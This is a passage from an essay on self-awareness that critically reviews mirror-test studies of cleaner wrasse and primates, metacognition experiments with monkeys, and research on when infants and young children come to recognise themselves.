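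The first eight fish all scraped at the brown dot on their throats once the researchers uncovered the mirror, on average 2.3 times an hour. None scraped there while a screen covered the mirror, or after an injection of clear gel. With the mirror uncovered, they scraped the rest of their bodies no more than before. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, count 37 passes among 38 fish tested with brown marks, a far higher rate than for any ape.

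The colour of the mark was essential. Six fish received a blue, a green and a brown mark in turn, and all six scraped at the brown mark and none at the others. (The 2025 review gives the number as five fish each for blue and green.) They also didn't turn their throats to the mirror more often when the mark was blue or green. Kohda and colleagues conclude that a fish won't remove a harmless mark, so other species may have failed because the marks meant nothing to them. This is a good reason to distrust failures, but it doesn't apply to the gorillas' failure, since they examined the marks on their wrists.

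Gallup interprets the colour differently. Cleaner wrasse have evolved to notice parasites on other fish, and he told National Geographic that a wrasse might mistake its reflection for another fish and scrape its own throat to alert that fish to a parasite there. The group had already tested something close to this by placing six marked fish in pairs on either side of clear glass, so that each saw a neighbour with a brown dot on its throat. None of them scraped their throats, though at least some should have if scraping were a signal to the other fish.

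De Waal's objection is harder to answer. The injection might leave something that the fish can feel, and seeing a dot in the same place might then be enough to make it scrape. He compares the fish to rhesus monkeys with surgical implants in their heads, which fail the ordinary test but use a mirror to groom around the implant. Kohda and colleagues injected some fish more deeply, and these scraped whether or not they had a mirror. Fish with the ordinary mark never scraped without one, so the mark didn't itch enough to cause scraping by itself, but the fish may still have felt something. Shumpei Sogawa, one of the researchers, comes close to de Waal's account in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals* (2026), where he says that marked fish were probably aware of something unusual on their bodies before they saw a mirror.

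The best reply to de Waal's objection that fish may feel the mark comes from an experiment with photographs. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed each of eight unmarked fish a photograph of itself with a brown dot added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats, though they had no mark to feel. None did so for an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. But the effect was small. One fish accounted for 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once, so another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment.

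Photographs also showed that the fish recognise themselves by their faces. Before they had seen a mirror, ten fish attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they attacked the strangers' photographs about 20 times and their own 1.4 times. The researchers then swapped the heads and bodies in the photographs. The fish attacked a stranger's face on their own body 19 times, but their own face on a stranger's body only twice.

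A fish that doesn't attack a photograph of its own face may find the face familiar without knowing that it is its own. Similarly, the man who finds the photograph of the boy might recognise him from several other pictures and still not know that he himself was the boy. Kohda and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing how fish responded to their own face and to that of a neighbour that had disappeared for a day and returned. Fish usually treat a returning neighbour as a threat, and these attacked the neighbour's photograph about nine times and their own about 1.5 times. But the fish may have learned from the mirror that their own face is harmless, because a reflection never attacks first and retreats whenever the fish does. Scraping its own throat after seeing a photograph is much better evidence that a fish recognises itself, because it connects the face to the fish's own body.

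### Recognition within two hours

In the 2022 experiments, five of nine fish that had never seen a mirror scraped at a brown mark within two hours. They scraped much less often than fish with mirror experience, and Kohda and colleagues said the result could count for or against self-recognition. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine more fish in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025) and watched them more closely. Most attacked the reflection first, for a median of about nine minutes. After a pause, all nine tested the reflection by approaching it, lining themselves up with it and watching it as they swam away. Six first scraped their throats only after this testing had stopped, all within two hours of first seeing the mirror.

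Sogawa and colleagues infer from this speed that the fish were self-aware before they ever saw a mirror, because learning an association would have taken longer. This is a weak argument, because some associations form very quickly. A rat that falls ill once after eating a new food will avoid that food afterwards. All nine fish also had the brown mark, so the study can't show how often unmarked fish scrape their throats when they first see a mirror.

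On the third and fourth days, three of the fish carried pieces of shrimp up from the bottom, dropped them next to the mirror, and followed them down while touching the glass. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were exploring how the mirror works. De Waal had already called it speculative to interpret the wrasse's odd movements in front of a mirror as tests of whether the reflection moved with them, and this interpretation seems speculative too.

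### What recognising oneself requires

An animal might recognise its reflection by matching the movements it sees to the movements it feels itself making. The psychologist Alain Morin thinks that passing the mark test need not show more than this ability. He distinguishes public self-awareness, awareness of what others can also see, such as one's appearance and behaviour, from private self-awareness, awareness of one's own emotions, sensations and goals. As Kohda and colleagues report his view, matching movements needs only the public kind, and no experiment on animals, including chimpanzees, has shown the private kind. He also holds that private self-awareness depends on speech.

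The matching would be much like the baby's comparison of muscle commands with returning signals, except that the animal also looks at a second body. The animal would learn that the body it sees is the one it feels. Rhesus monkeys seem not to know this. In an experiment that Anderson and Gallup describe, monkeys had to find hidden food by watching their own hand in a mirror, and they threatened the hand when it came near the food. Chimpanzees solved the problem easily.

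Matching movements can't explain how a wrasse recognises a photograph, because a photograph doesn't move. Kohda and colleagues infer that the fish has an inner image of its own face, probably formed by matching movements during its first hours or days with the mirror. This seems plausible, because many fish can recognise the faces of others. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* (Kohda, Sogawa and Sowersby, 2024) reports evidence of this in ten species. A fish that can remember a neighbour's face can presumably remember its own once it has seen it.

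The group also claims that an inner image is a mental state, so a fish that has one has private self-awareness. This confuses having a mental state with being aware of it. Others can see one's face, and remembering what it looks like is still awareness of one's appearance. To have private self-awareness in Morin's sense, the fish would have to be aware of the image as an image, or of its own hunger or fear, and nothing it did requires such awareness.

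A later experiment has the same difficulty. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10% larger than themselves, the same size or 10% smaller. At first the fish were aggressive towards all three. After eight of them spent a week with a mirror, those eight were less aggressive towards strangers of their own size or larger. They also went back to the mirror more often when the stranger was large. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the fish carry an image of their own size and consult the mirror on purpose. But a fish that has spent days fighting its reflection, a rival it could never beat, might also learn to avoid any fish at least that big. Even if Kobayashi and colleagues are right, the self-knowledge they found is knowledge of the body.

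Gallup's own interpretation attributes the most abilities to animals. He came to think that an animal that recognises itself also has a sense of its past and future, can attribute mental states to others, and could understand death. Kohda and colleagues reject this, reasonably arguing that each ability needs its own test. They note that some people with brain damage cannot recognise themselves in mirrors but still understand other people's minds.

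The simplest explanation that fits the photograph results is that a wrasse remembers which visible face belongs to the body it feels. The wrasse therefore represents its body as its own, unlike the man with the photograph, who sees the face but does not connect it to himself. This is much less than thinking about its own character, such as its tendency to cheat clients.

### Monkeys that know when they have forgotten

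Rhesus monkeys do badly with mirrors but well on a test of what they know about their own memories. Robert Hampton reported the memory result in 2001 in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. Two monkeys saw a picture appear on a screen and then disappear. After a delay, they could often choose whether to take a memory test, but on other trials they had to take it. The test was to pick the picture they had seen from among four. They won a peanut for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If they declined the test, they got a less attractive food pellet.

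The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice. They chose before the four pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been judging how hard the options looked. On trials where Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the test more often. They seem to have used some sign of whether they remembered.

This is metacognition, but the monkeys need not have thought "I have forgotten." Kohda and colleagues note that some researchers explain such results by learned associations. A monkey could learn that the pellet is the better choice when no picture comes to mind. Even then, it would be responding to the state of its own memory, which an observer can't see. Nicholson and colleagues had people make the kind of bets that researchers use with monkeys. Judging how others felt at the same time hardly affected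 the bets, so a monkey may be able to monitor its memory without mindreading.

Kohda and colleagues suggest that an inner image of oneself may have to come before metacognition. If so, Hampton's monkeys must have such an image, even though the mark test didn't detect it. Alternatively, the two abilities may be independent. A monkey could track its own memory and still threaten its own hand in a mirror, because one ability concerns what its brain has stored and the other concerns what its body looks like. De Waal mentions that macaques can also tell a cursor they control from one that moves by itself, so they have some sense of their own actions. "Self-awareness" seems more likely to cover several abilities than a single one that mirror tests keep failing to detect.

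So far the dissociation has been shown in only one direction. Showing the other would require an animal that recognises itself in a mirror but can't tell whether it remembers something. The cleaner wrasse is an obvious candidate, and a version of Hampton's experiment for fish would be worth doing. Hampton's result is mildly encouraging for higher-order theorists who want to count monkeys as conscious, since it suggests that monkeys represent at least some of their own mental states.

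### Whether self-awareness evolved once

Gallup's results suggested that self-awareness arose once, in an ancestor of the great apes and humans. This hypothesis explains why macaques fail the mirror test so completely, though they learn most other things about as well as apes do. On this view, gorillas are an exception, perhaps a species that is losing the ability, and every success outside the apes must have some explanation other than self-awareness. That was easier to argue when the successes were one elephant and two magpies than it is now that they include 37 fish.

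De Waal thinks that self-awareness comes in degrees. In his view, every animal needs some knowledge of itself. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it jumps. He thinks apes have the most self-awareness, while animals such as macaques have an intermediate amount that training can raise. He places cleaner wrasse at about the same level as monkeys. Evidence from capuchin monkeys supports his view, since they treat their reflection differently from a stranger as soon as they see it. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey. Capuchins don't seem to recognise themselves, but they don't seem to mistake the reflection for a stranger either.

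A single scale of self-consciousness would have to rank macaques above or below cleaner wrasse, but macaques monitor their own memories and cleaner wrasse recognise photographs of themselves. Unless one of these findings is wrong, there may be no overall order. Millière found no overall order when he tried to rank the human forms of self-consciousness. De Waal's view could still hold as the claim that each ability comes in degrees.

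Kohda and colleagues propose instead that the ancestors of fish, birds and mammals already had an inner image of themselves about 450 million years ago. On this view, most vertebrates have inherited it, and most failures of the mark test are false negatives. They favour this partly because they can't see why a few unrelated species would have evolved the ability separately. But according to their own work, a cleaner wrasse may deal with up to 3,000 clients a day, some of which chase it if it bites them, so it has to keep track of individuals far more than most fish do. That need could have led self-recognition to evolve separately in wrasse, just as wings evolved separately in birds and bats.

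No failure can count against the shared-ancestry account if researchers can blame every failure on an uninteresting mark. Kohda and colleagues suggest testing the account by repeating the experiments with marks that matter to each species. The marmosets with chocolate on their heads are a partial example, and they failed. Kohda and colleagues take this as a probable sign that marmosets don't recognise their own faces, although they can use a mirror to find food. A few more results like that in other families would make the account hard to maintain.

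All three accounts depend on what "self-awareness" means. If it means sensing one's own movements as distinct from changes in the world, it probably dates back to the first animals that used a nervous system to move, and Kohda and colleagues would attribute it to worms and insects. If it means thinking about oneself as someone with beliefs and a future, no mirror test has shown it in any animal.

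### What the tests can still decide

Passing the mark test doesn't show that an animal is conscious. Engineers have programmed robots to make some of the same movements in front of a mirror, and Ota and Nakano's experiment with hidden faces suggests that a response to one's own image need not involve experience. Someone who already thinks that fish feel things may reasonably take the wrasse to be conscious of its own body, but a doubter can accept every result and say that the fish processes information about its face without being aware of anything.

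Failing the mirror test doesn't show that an animal lacks self-consciousness, let alone consciousness. Dogs take little interest in mirrors, but they spend longer sniffing their own urine when an experimenter has added another smell to it. A macaque that attacks its reflection is presumably angry or frightened, and it can feel that way without knowing that the reflection is its own. We can therefore decide whether monkeys suffer without first settling whether they recognize themselves in mirrors.

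The tests can answer more specific questions. Showing chimpanzees marked photographs of themselves, as the Osaka group did with fish, would show whether they too remember their own faces or rely on movement. Repeating the wrasse experiments in another laboratory, with paint instead of an injection if possible, would settle de Waal's worry that the fish can feel the marks. Giving the same animals both the mirror test and Hampton's memory task would show whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. If they don't, it will be hard to believe that a single mechanism makes animals aware of themselves.

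These experiments can neither detect nor rule out the implicit self-awareness that phenomenologists describe. Zahavi and Kriegel ascribe it to every conscious animal, including those that attack their own reflections.

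## What infants and young children show

Monkeys that fail the mark test usually go on failing it, but most Western children fail it at the age of one and pass it by the age of two. Psychologists can therefore study the same child before and after she recognises herself. If babies have experiences long before they pass the test, but no awareness of themselves until then, experience can occur without self-consciousness. Both premises are hard to prove, because a baby can't say what she feels or whether she is aware of herself.

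### Whether newborns have experiences

Until the 1980s many doctors thought that newborns reacted to injury only by reflex, and surgeons operated on babies without anaesthetic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence from behaviour and the brain has since convinced many experts that newborns feel pain. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, questioned 247 people at two conferences, most of them neuroscientists, philosophers or psychologists. Three quarters thought that newborns are conscious. The most common view was that consciousness begins in the later part of pregnancy (44%) and self-consciousness after the age of six months (49%). The survey did not define "self-consciousness", so some of the 22% who dated it to the first six months may have meant bodily self-consciousness.

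In 2013, Sid Kouider and colleagues published the best-known search for a sign of consciousness in babies' brains. They flashed faces for various short times between patterns that hid them. In adults, a face that lasts just long enough to notice triggers an extra brain response after about 300 milliseconds, which briefer faces don't trigger. The team tested 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months and found a similar jump in a slower response. In the older infants it started about 750 milliseconds after the face appeared, while in the five-month-olds it was weaker and started at about 900 milliseconds.

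This evidence rests on an analogy with adults. Researchers know what the response means in adults because adults can report what they saw, but babies cannot confirm that it means the same in them. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, a later study with hidden images, notes that researchers have also linked the slow response to recognition memory. The jump might therefore mark the point at which a baby's brain can store a face, whether or not the baby experiences it. The experiment also does not show when consciousness begins, since a younger baby might feel hunger or pain without responding to faces in this way.

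Passos-Ferreira (2023), in *Are Infants Conscious?*, accepts that behaviour alone can't settle whether infants are conscious. A two-month-old who smiles at her mother may consciously recognise her, or the smile may be automatic. Passos-Ferreira proposes finding out which behaviours and brain processes accompany consciousness in adults, then looking for them in babies. She thinks the evidence as a whole, including that about pain, gives strong reason to believe that newborns are conscious. This method seems sensible, but its results depend on which adult brain processes are taken to matter. Higher-order theorists who think consciousness requires monitoring by the prefrontal cortex can reply that a young baby may not be conscious at all. Anyone who uses babies to show that experience comes before awareness of one's own mental states has to argue against these theorists first. Pain is the best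 case to use against them, because few people can believe that a screaming newborn feels nothing.

### Telling one's own body from other things

*Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self* describes a study in which infants a few weeks old touched about twenty different places on their bodies with each hand. When a baby touches her cheek, she feels the touch in both her hand and her cheek, but when she touches a blanket, she feels it only in her hand. This difference could help her learn which things are parts of her.

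By five months babies can match what they feel to what they see. In 1985 Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson showed infants two videos side by side, one of the infant's own legs live and the other of legs whose movements didn't match. The five-month-olds looked longer at the legs that didn't match, so they must have noticed the difference. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* cites evidence that infants whose mothers respond to them more often show the opposite preference, looking longer at live video of their own legs than at delayed video.

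Either preference shows that a baby detects the match between her kicks and the picture. It doesn't show that she thinks the legs are hers, since she might treat the picture as a toy that moves whenever she kicks. So this evidence doesn't show that she can do more than the robot that sorts changes into those it caused and those it didn't.

In 2002, Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano showed four- and nine-month-olds either live video of themselves or live video of an adult who copied whatever they did. Infants of both ages looked and smiled more at the adult, and the nine-month-olds also did more to engage the adult. Both videos responded to the infants' movements, so the infants couldn't have told them apart by that alone. But an adult's face differs from a baby's, and the adult's copying would have lagged slightly. The infants may have preferred a playful stranger to an image that did nothing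 of its own.

Infants also learn what they look like. Rigato (2024), in *This is me*, recorded brain responses in infants aged six to eight months and found an early response that was stronger for their own faces. To help control for familiarity, the experiment compared each infant's face with her mother's as well as another baby's. Even so, a baby could learn that one face moves whenever she does without thinking that it is hers.

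### From the mirror to false beliefs

In Western countries, about half of children pass the mark test at 18 months and nearly all by 24 months (Southgate, 2026, *How does the developing mind construct a self?*). Children who pass are also more likely to use words such as "me" and to show embarrassment and empathy. When Southgate and her colleagues compared 18-month-olds who passed with those who failed, the ones who passed had stronger connections between frontal, temporal and parietal areas that overlap with the default network.

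Southgate thinks that these children have acquired a concept of themselves. In her sense, a concept is something a child can use even when the thing it stands for isn't affecting the child's senses. A baby can feel her foot without having a concept of herself, but she needs one to think about herself as someone other people can see. Southgate expects the concept to contain very little at first. A toddler may represent only that she can see things and that others can see her, then add her preferences, past and character over several years.

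Children understand false beliefs much later. When an experimenter moves a toy without someone seeing, three-year-olds tend to say that the person will look in the new place, where the children know the toy is. Most children pass this test at about four.

In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington gave children a similar test about their own minds. They showed them a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds then said that another child would expect to find pencils in the closed box, and that they themselves had expected pencils. This fits Carruthers's view that people use the same ability to understand themselves and others. Nichols and Stich can reply that their monitor detects beliefs a person has now, while Gopnik and Astington asked about a belief the child had just given up. The result is therefore better evidence about how children explain and remember their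 beliefs than about how they detect them. It also suggests that what a child gains at 18 months doesn't yet include a full understanding of herself as someone who can be wrong.

### Children who leave the mark alone

The usual age of 18 months for passing the mirror test comes from studies in a small part of the world. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) put a mark on the faces of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years, and almost none tried to touch or remove it. They then compared 133 children aged three to four and a half in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru with children in the United States and Canada. Most of the North American children tried to touch or remove the mark, but far fewer of the others did.

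A six-year-old who talks about herself and her family clearly has some idea of herself, so these results count against the test, at least as a universal measure. According to The Psychologist, Broesch's team suggested that the children had less experience with mirrors, and that adults in these communities encourage children to comply rather than act on their own initiative. A child who notices the mark on her face may well leave it there because a strange adult is watching.

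Culture also seems to affect toddlers, who are unlikely to be held back by manners. In a study of children aged 15 to 18 months, 47% of Scottish children, 41% of Turkish children and 15% of Zambian children passed the mirror test. The Turkish group had only 22 children, so the small gap between the Scottish and Turkish figures means little. Scottish mothers tended to talk to their children from a distance, while Zambian mothers used more physical contact. The Zambian children did best on a second task, in which toddlers tried to pick up a mat they were standing on and had to realise that their own body was the obstacle. Neither the Scottish nor the Zambian children were simply slower to become self-aware, since each group did better on one of the tests.

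Living in a city may matter as much as nationality. Joscha Kärtner, Heidi Keller and colleagues found higher pass rates in urban Germany and urban India than in rural India and Cameroon. These comparisons can't separate the effects of mirrors, schooling and parenting, but they do show that brain growth alone doesn't determine the age at which children pass.

### Practice at finding a touch

UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes an experiment in which Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and colleagues put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers aged about 14 months, who reached up to touch them. The experimenters then turned the toddlers to a mirror, where they could watch themselves reaching. A second group saw the mirror in the laboratory but had no discs. The researchers gave both groups the mark test every month until they passed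 or reached 21 months. Toddlers who had done more face-touching recognised themselves about two months earlier than children usually do.

Lockman calls exploring the body "the gateway to self-knowledge". That may be right, but the training closely resembled the test. The toddlers practised reaching for a place on their own face while looking at it in a mirror, which is what the mark test requires. Chang's monkeys also passed after similar practice, but Anderson and Gallup dismissed their success. The toddlers' success is better evidence of self-recognition, because they had no food reward, the paint on their faces didn't vibrate, and their training was much closer to what babies already do. Still, practice might have taught them only to match a spot in the mirror to a place on their face.

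*Just Before I Recognize Myself* (2018) describes another experiment, in which 18-month-olds looked at photographs of themselves and of another child while a hand touched both faces in the pictures. The experimenters touched the infant's own face either in time with the pictures or out of time. Children who had not yet passed the mark test looked longer at their own photograph, regardless of the timing. They apparently already knew something about their own face but still lacked whatever it takes to reach for a mark on it.

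### Remembering what someone else saw

Southgate has also proposed that before babies have a concept of themselves, they give priority in memory to what other people are attending to. She calls this tendency an *altercentric bias*. Adults, by contrast, remember information better when it concerns them. Babies can do little for themselves and depend on others to show them what matters, and they have no self-concept to make their own view of an event stand out. If their view conflicts with another person's, they should remember the other person's, and the bias should fade as they begin to represent themselves.

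Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested this with eight-month-olds. The infants watched an animation in which a ball moved behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then dropped to reveal an empty space. Infants look longer at things that surprise them. When nobody else was in the scene, they looked longer if the ball was missing from behind the second screen, where it should have been. In the main version, a woman in the background watched the ball go behind the first screen, and curtains then hid her while it moved behind the second. These infants looked longer when the ball was missing from behind the first screen, as if they expected it where she had last seen it. A second group of 32 infants made the same mistake. They had watched the ball's second move as closely as infants who saw no woman,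 so her disappearance had not simply distracted them.

Another part of the experiment fits the proposal less well. When the woman saw the ball reach its final place, the babies showed no expectation either way, although they should have remembered it there especially clearly because her view and theirs agreed. Manea and colleagues found a hint that infants who looked back and forth between the woman and the ball did remember its final place, but only by dividing up the infants afterwards. By 12 months, infants no longer made the mistake, but when the woman had missed the move, they didn't reliably remember the right place either.

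Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, repeated the test but measured how much the infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. They tested 97 infants of about nine months and 79 of about 18 months. If the woman had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened more when the object reappeared from its real location. The 18-month-olds' pupils briefly widened more when it reappeared from the empty location, so they seem to have remembered correctly. The mistake at eight or nine months is therefore fairly well supported, although Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann was on both teams.

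The mistake could disappear for reasons other than a growing sense of self, because babies also learn to crawl, point and attend for longer during those months. Tebbe and colleagues looked for a link with mirror recognition among the 18-month-olds, but had too little data to tell whether there was one.

The best evidence for the link comes from Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*. They showed 73 infants of about 18 months new toys and put each toy in either the infant's box or the box of a puppet called Sven. Later they showed a picture of each toy beside a slightly altered version, to see whether the infant could tell them apart. Infants who failed the mark test remembered only Sven's toys. Those who passed tended to remember their own toys better than Sven's, but the evidence for this was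 weak, and their memory of their own toys wasn't reliably better than chance. In a second experiment, 82 children aged 20 to 40 months clearly remembered their own toys and not the other character's.

The infants who passed the mirror test and those who failed were almost the same age and scored alike on a test of self-control, so general maturity is an unlikely explanation. A third factor, such as how parents talk about ownership, might still explain both the mirror and memory results. The memory test didn't require infants to look in a mirror or touch their own faces, so those shared demands are unlikely to explain the link. A child who had always recognised herself but failed the mirror test because she didn't care about marks should have remembered her own toys too.

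The proposal could also explain why babies sometimes seem to understand false beliefs three years before they pass the standard test. A baby who misremembers the ball as being where a woman last saw it will expect the woman to look there, without having any idea what she believes. Older children have their own view, which can conflict with hers. Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, tested 50 infants aged 18 months and found signs of this conflict in those who passed the mark test. Their pupils widened more when the ball had moved to another box without the woman seeing than when it had left the scene. The difference appeared in moment-to-moment pupil size but not in averages over longer periods, so the study needs repeating.

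However, Tebbe and colleagues found no sign that nine-month-olds used their mistaken memory to predict where the woman would reach. The 18-month-olds they tested expected her to reach for the object's real location even when she couldn't have known it was there. Other laboratories have also failed to replicate earlier reported findings that infants predict actions from false beliefs. The memory bias may be real without helping babies understand other people.

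The bias is compatible with babies having some kind of self-awareness. Zahavi and Kriegel could say that the ball appeared to the baby herself both when she watched it with the woman and when she watched alone, and that she merely forgot the second event sooner. Babies under 18 months seem to lack a concept of themselves that could make "my toy" more memorable than "Sven's toy".

### How being looked at might lead to a concept of oneself

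Southgate's latest paper tries to explain where that concept comes from. A baby's brain can usually predict her heartbeat and therefore ignore it. Eye contact changes the baby's heart rate, and Southgate suggests that this unexpected change makes the baby aware of a bodily feeling, which she comes to associate with being looked at. Towards the end of the first year, infants also understand that a person's gaze has a target. So when her father looks into her eyes, the baby looks for the target of his gaze but has no concept of it. Southgate thinks the bodily feeling fills this gap and gives the baby her first concept of herself.

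Tallon-Baudry's view that heartbeat signals give the brain a point of reference is similar, but Southgate adds a step from the signal to a thought. A baby wouldn't learn from a feeling in her chest alone that she is one thing among others. She could learn it by looking for what her father is looking at, because he also looks at toys and at her mother. But she might still form the idea of "what he looks at when I feel this" without the idea that it is *her*.

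Two studies give a little support to parts of Southgate's account. In one, six-month-olds who had more eye contact with their caregivers were better at detecting their own heartbeats. In the other, eye contact at three months predicted mirror recognition at 18 to 20 months. Both findings are correlations, and parents who look at their babies a lot probably differ in other ways. Children born blind would provide a stronger test. Southgate allows that speech and affectionate touch can also change a baby's heart rate, so her account doesn't imply that blind children never form a concept of themselves. But if eye contact is as powerful as she thinks, they should show this concept later than sighted children do, even on tests that don't require sight.

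### What a delay proves

The late arrival of mirror recognition has three possible explanations. A new mechanism may have started working, an old mechanism may have acquired new content, or an old capacity may have become measurable. The same explanations apply when a child first says "tractor" at 22 months. She may have only just learned to talk, she may have been talking for months but only just seen a tractor, or she may have known the word for weeks without saying it when her parents were listening.

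The order in which children's abilities develop can't by itself settle which view is right, or even show that a later ability depends on an earlier one. For example, babies usually cut their first teeth before they talk, but they don't need teeth to learn words.

If children already have a capacity before a test detects it, an easier or more suitable test should detect it earlier or in more children. The Kenyan children suggest that this sometimes happens, because a test that a talkative six-year-old fails must be missing something. It is less clear that infants under one year have a hidden concept of themselves. Matching movements and remembering a face can explain their responses to live video and to their own faces, and the man with the photograph could remember a face without recognising himself. The toy experiment also counts against the idea that the capacity was there all along, because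 passing the mark test went with a change in what infants remembered, even though the memory test involved no mirror.

If self-consciousness is an existing mechanism applied to oneself, infants should already use that mechanism on other things. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider report evidence of this in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016). They showed 55 one-year-olds a barely visible face on the left or right of a screen. Each infant looked to one side and could wait there for the face to return, look to the other side or give up. Infants persisted longer when their first choice had been correct, and their brains responded differently to mistakes. If infants can judge their own choices at 12 months, they may lack a concept of themselves to combine with that ability. This fits Newen and Montemayor's view that self-consciousness is general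 alertness applied to oneself with the help of metacognition. But the infants may have responded only to the strength of the impression the face made, as Hampton's monkeys may have responded to a memory trace. In that case, the kind of metacognition that Newen and Montemayor require could still be new at 18 months.

A new mechanism should change several of a child's abilities at about the same time, whatever she has practised. Mirror recognition is associated with changes in memory, pupil responses and brain connections. But in the toy experiment, children's use of "I", "me" or their own names had no detectable relation to how well they remembered their own toys. More importantly, a new concept could also change several abilities together. A toddler who acquires the concept of money can begin to understand shops, saving and theft at about the same time, and we don't explain this by a new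 brain mechanism for money.

Training could help separate these explanations. Chinn's team could give their toddlers Grosse Wiesmann's memory test as well as the mark test. If touch practice also led them to remember their own toys earlier, that would favour a new content, because the practice would have supplied something their general abilities could use. If they only passed the mark test earlier, the practice would probably have taught them the test. Neither result would rule out a mechanism that needs experience to get started, just as children need to hear speech before they can talk. The clearest evidence for a separate mechanism would be a child who learned to see, remember, speak and understand other people at the normal rate but never came to think of herself as herself, much as some people grow up with good eyesight but never learn to recognise faces.
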